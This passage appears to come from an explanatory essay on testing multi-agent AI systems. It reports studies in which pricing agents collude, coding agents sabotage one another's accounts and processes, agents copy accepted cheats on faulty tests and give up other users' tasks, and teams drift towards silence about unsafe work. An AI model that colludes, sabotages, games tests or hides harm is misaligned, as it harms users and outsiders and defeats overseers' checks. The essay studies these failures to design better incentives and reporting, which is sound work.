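A fair comparison should also give both sides the same amount of computation. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, matched computation in about 7,950 simulated customer conversations. They concluded that a single agent should be the default rather than the kind of team they tested, an orchestrator with two helpers. In football, the single agent would be one policy that controls all eleven players. If that policy beats the team by a wide margin, the designer knows that better coordination is possible.

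### Price floors and sabotage

The opposite problem arises when agents that should compete cooperate instead. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete by setting prices. All had the same wholesale costs, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

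Closing the communication channel is therefore not enough to prevent collusion, which doesn't depend on language. Earlier research, recounted in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), found that even simple reinforcement learners can reach prices above the competitive level. A test has to cover prices as well as messages, and it should include sellers that differ from one another. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for example, varies how much of their competitors' price history sellers can see.

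Anthropic also tested agents whose instructions couldn't all be carried out. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, agents of every model tested began to sabotage one another. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

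How the runs ended depended on the model. In 98 per cent of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a truce, though sometimes only after one had already locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the conflict peacefully by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The losers gave up their tasks, so two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

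Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a limited job queue flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million. Agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and then defected together. A team of identical agents may therefore pass every test and later fail in a situation that all of them handle badly. This is another reason to try mixed teams.

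### Cheating that spreads between teammates

The first check relies on an accurate measure of success, but agents can learn to game the measure and then teach one another how. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code could not pass. Agents were told to report such flaws and not to write code that targeted particular tests. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

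When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which the system labelled as accepted if it passed the tests. When agents saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison comes from teams working freely, so some of the difference could reflect problems on which cheating was easier. Vaid therefore also planted accepted cheats in the record and varied their number:

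| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheat was enough to make a large difference. Luna's starting rate was high because agents were told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even though they had no cheat to copy, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

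Rejecting cheats only partly stopped them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated, perhaps because they could learn the method from it. Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the system had already accepted. In networks of 256 agents with a single planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds without warnings, but to only 12 per cent when honest agents posted them.

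A second experiment found a much smaller effect. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, placed 1,260 agents from seven models in teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate stayed silent, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 66.2 per cent when it admitted cheating and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the problem honestly.

The average combines models that behaved very differently. The two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, usually before the teammate had posted anything. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated some of the time, so the messages could move its rate either way. That rate rose from 78.3 per cent to 98.3 after the admission and fell to 45.0 after the honest message. Ozer and colleagues also gave every agent a different task, so the teammate's message contained no code to copy and no sign that anyone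 had accepted the cheat, whereas Vaid's agents had both. Together, the experiments suggest that a confession alone has a modest effect, while working code with official approval has a large one.

### Paying for accepted work

These agents copied cheats without any further training. Training on accepted output would add a direct incentive. Suppose an accepted solution earns 1, the visible test is faulty, and hidden tests catch a cheat with probability h. Honest code earns nothing, so cheating pays unless the hidden tests catch every cheat. If the designer also pays r for correctly reporting the faulty test and deducts f for a cheat that gets caught, reporting pays better when

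r > (1 − h) − hf

When hidden tests catch 90 per cent of cheats and there is no deduction, any r above 0.1 is enough. If they catch only half, r has to exceed 0.5. The designer should reward only reports that turn out to be right, or agents could earn r by declaring every hard problem faulty.

Sharing the reward doesn't stop agents from cheating on a faulty test, and may make the problem worse. If every member is rewarded when work is accepted, honest members gain from a teammate's cheating and lose by exposing it. If members are instead credited individually using the same faulty test, the cheating would count as the most valuable contribution.

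Cheating can also attract more work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that reinforcement learning on coding tasks brought out and strengthened cheating in four open models, and that the cheating then spread to other agents. Cheating also brought agents more task assignments, and it persisted when the system chose among several candidate solutions. A manager that assigns work based on how often an agent's past work was accepted would therefore give more work to agents that cheat.

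Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before then. Letting honest agents reverse an acceptance might also help, since a line in the record stating that an audit had reversed one cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might help too, but Vaid didn't test that.

### When a loyal team harms outsiders

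All of these checks test whether the agents serve their team. Price-fixing sellers would pass, because they don't free ride, they trust one another, and their joint profit is high. Better incentives within the team would only make them better at overcharging customers.

Suppose the sellers pay 10 for each unit and ten buyers each want one. Five of the buyers would pay up to 20, and the other five up to 14.

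| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| 14 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 19 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

A designer who counts only the sellers should choose a price of 19. A designer who counts everyone equally should reject 19, because half the buyers drop out, but can choose either 11 or 14, which differ only in who gets the money. If the designer maximises the sellers' profit plus λ times the buyers' gain, the best of these prices is 19 when λ is below 0.2, 14 when it is between 0.2 and 1, and 11 when it is above 1. No learning algorithm can find the right λ, because the choice of λ defines what counts as a good result.

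The same choice arises in less obvious cases. With the shared token budget, stopping another user's job usually raised the total but took something from a user who hadn't agreed. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied business-style teams on 12 tasks in two settings, an AI consultancy and an AI software team. The teams' solutions were more effective than a single agent's but less ethical. A designer who tested each agent alone, or scored the team only on its client's goals, would have missed the drop in ethics.

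One remedy is to include outsiders' welfare in the objective, as λ does for the buyers, if the designer can measure it. A simulated market would then need buyers whose gains and losses count. In football, the reward could penalize injuring an opponent but not beating one. Another remedy is a fixed limit, such as a ban on agreeing prices, that applies however large the profit from breaking it. But a ban on agreements doesn't prevent harm that happens without one. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which shopping platforms and sellers harmed consumers by separately learning strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. The designer therefore has to compare outsiders' results with and without the team, much as a difference reward compares the team's results with and without a single member.

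The objective can also reward agents separately for telling people about harm. Otherwise a team may learn to keep quiet, as *Avalon-M1*'s agents largely did when they trained on a collective reward. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) studies a game in which any of several witnesses can stop an unsafe task by reporting it. If audits are frequent enough, the team can do best when everyone reports, but agents that share one policy can still drift towards silence and stay there. Tightening oversight after a problem appears may then be too late, so a designer should reward reports from the start of training and include a few unsafe tasks in every later test.
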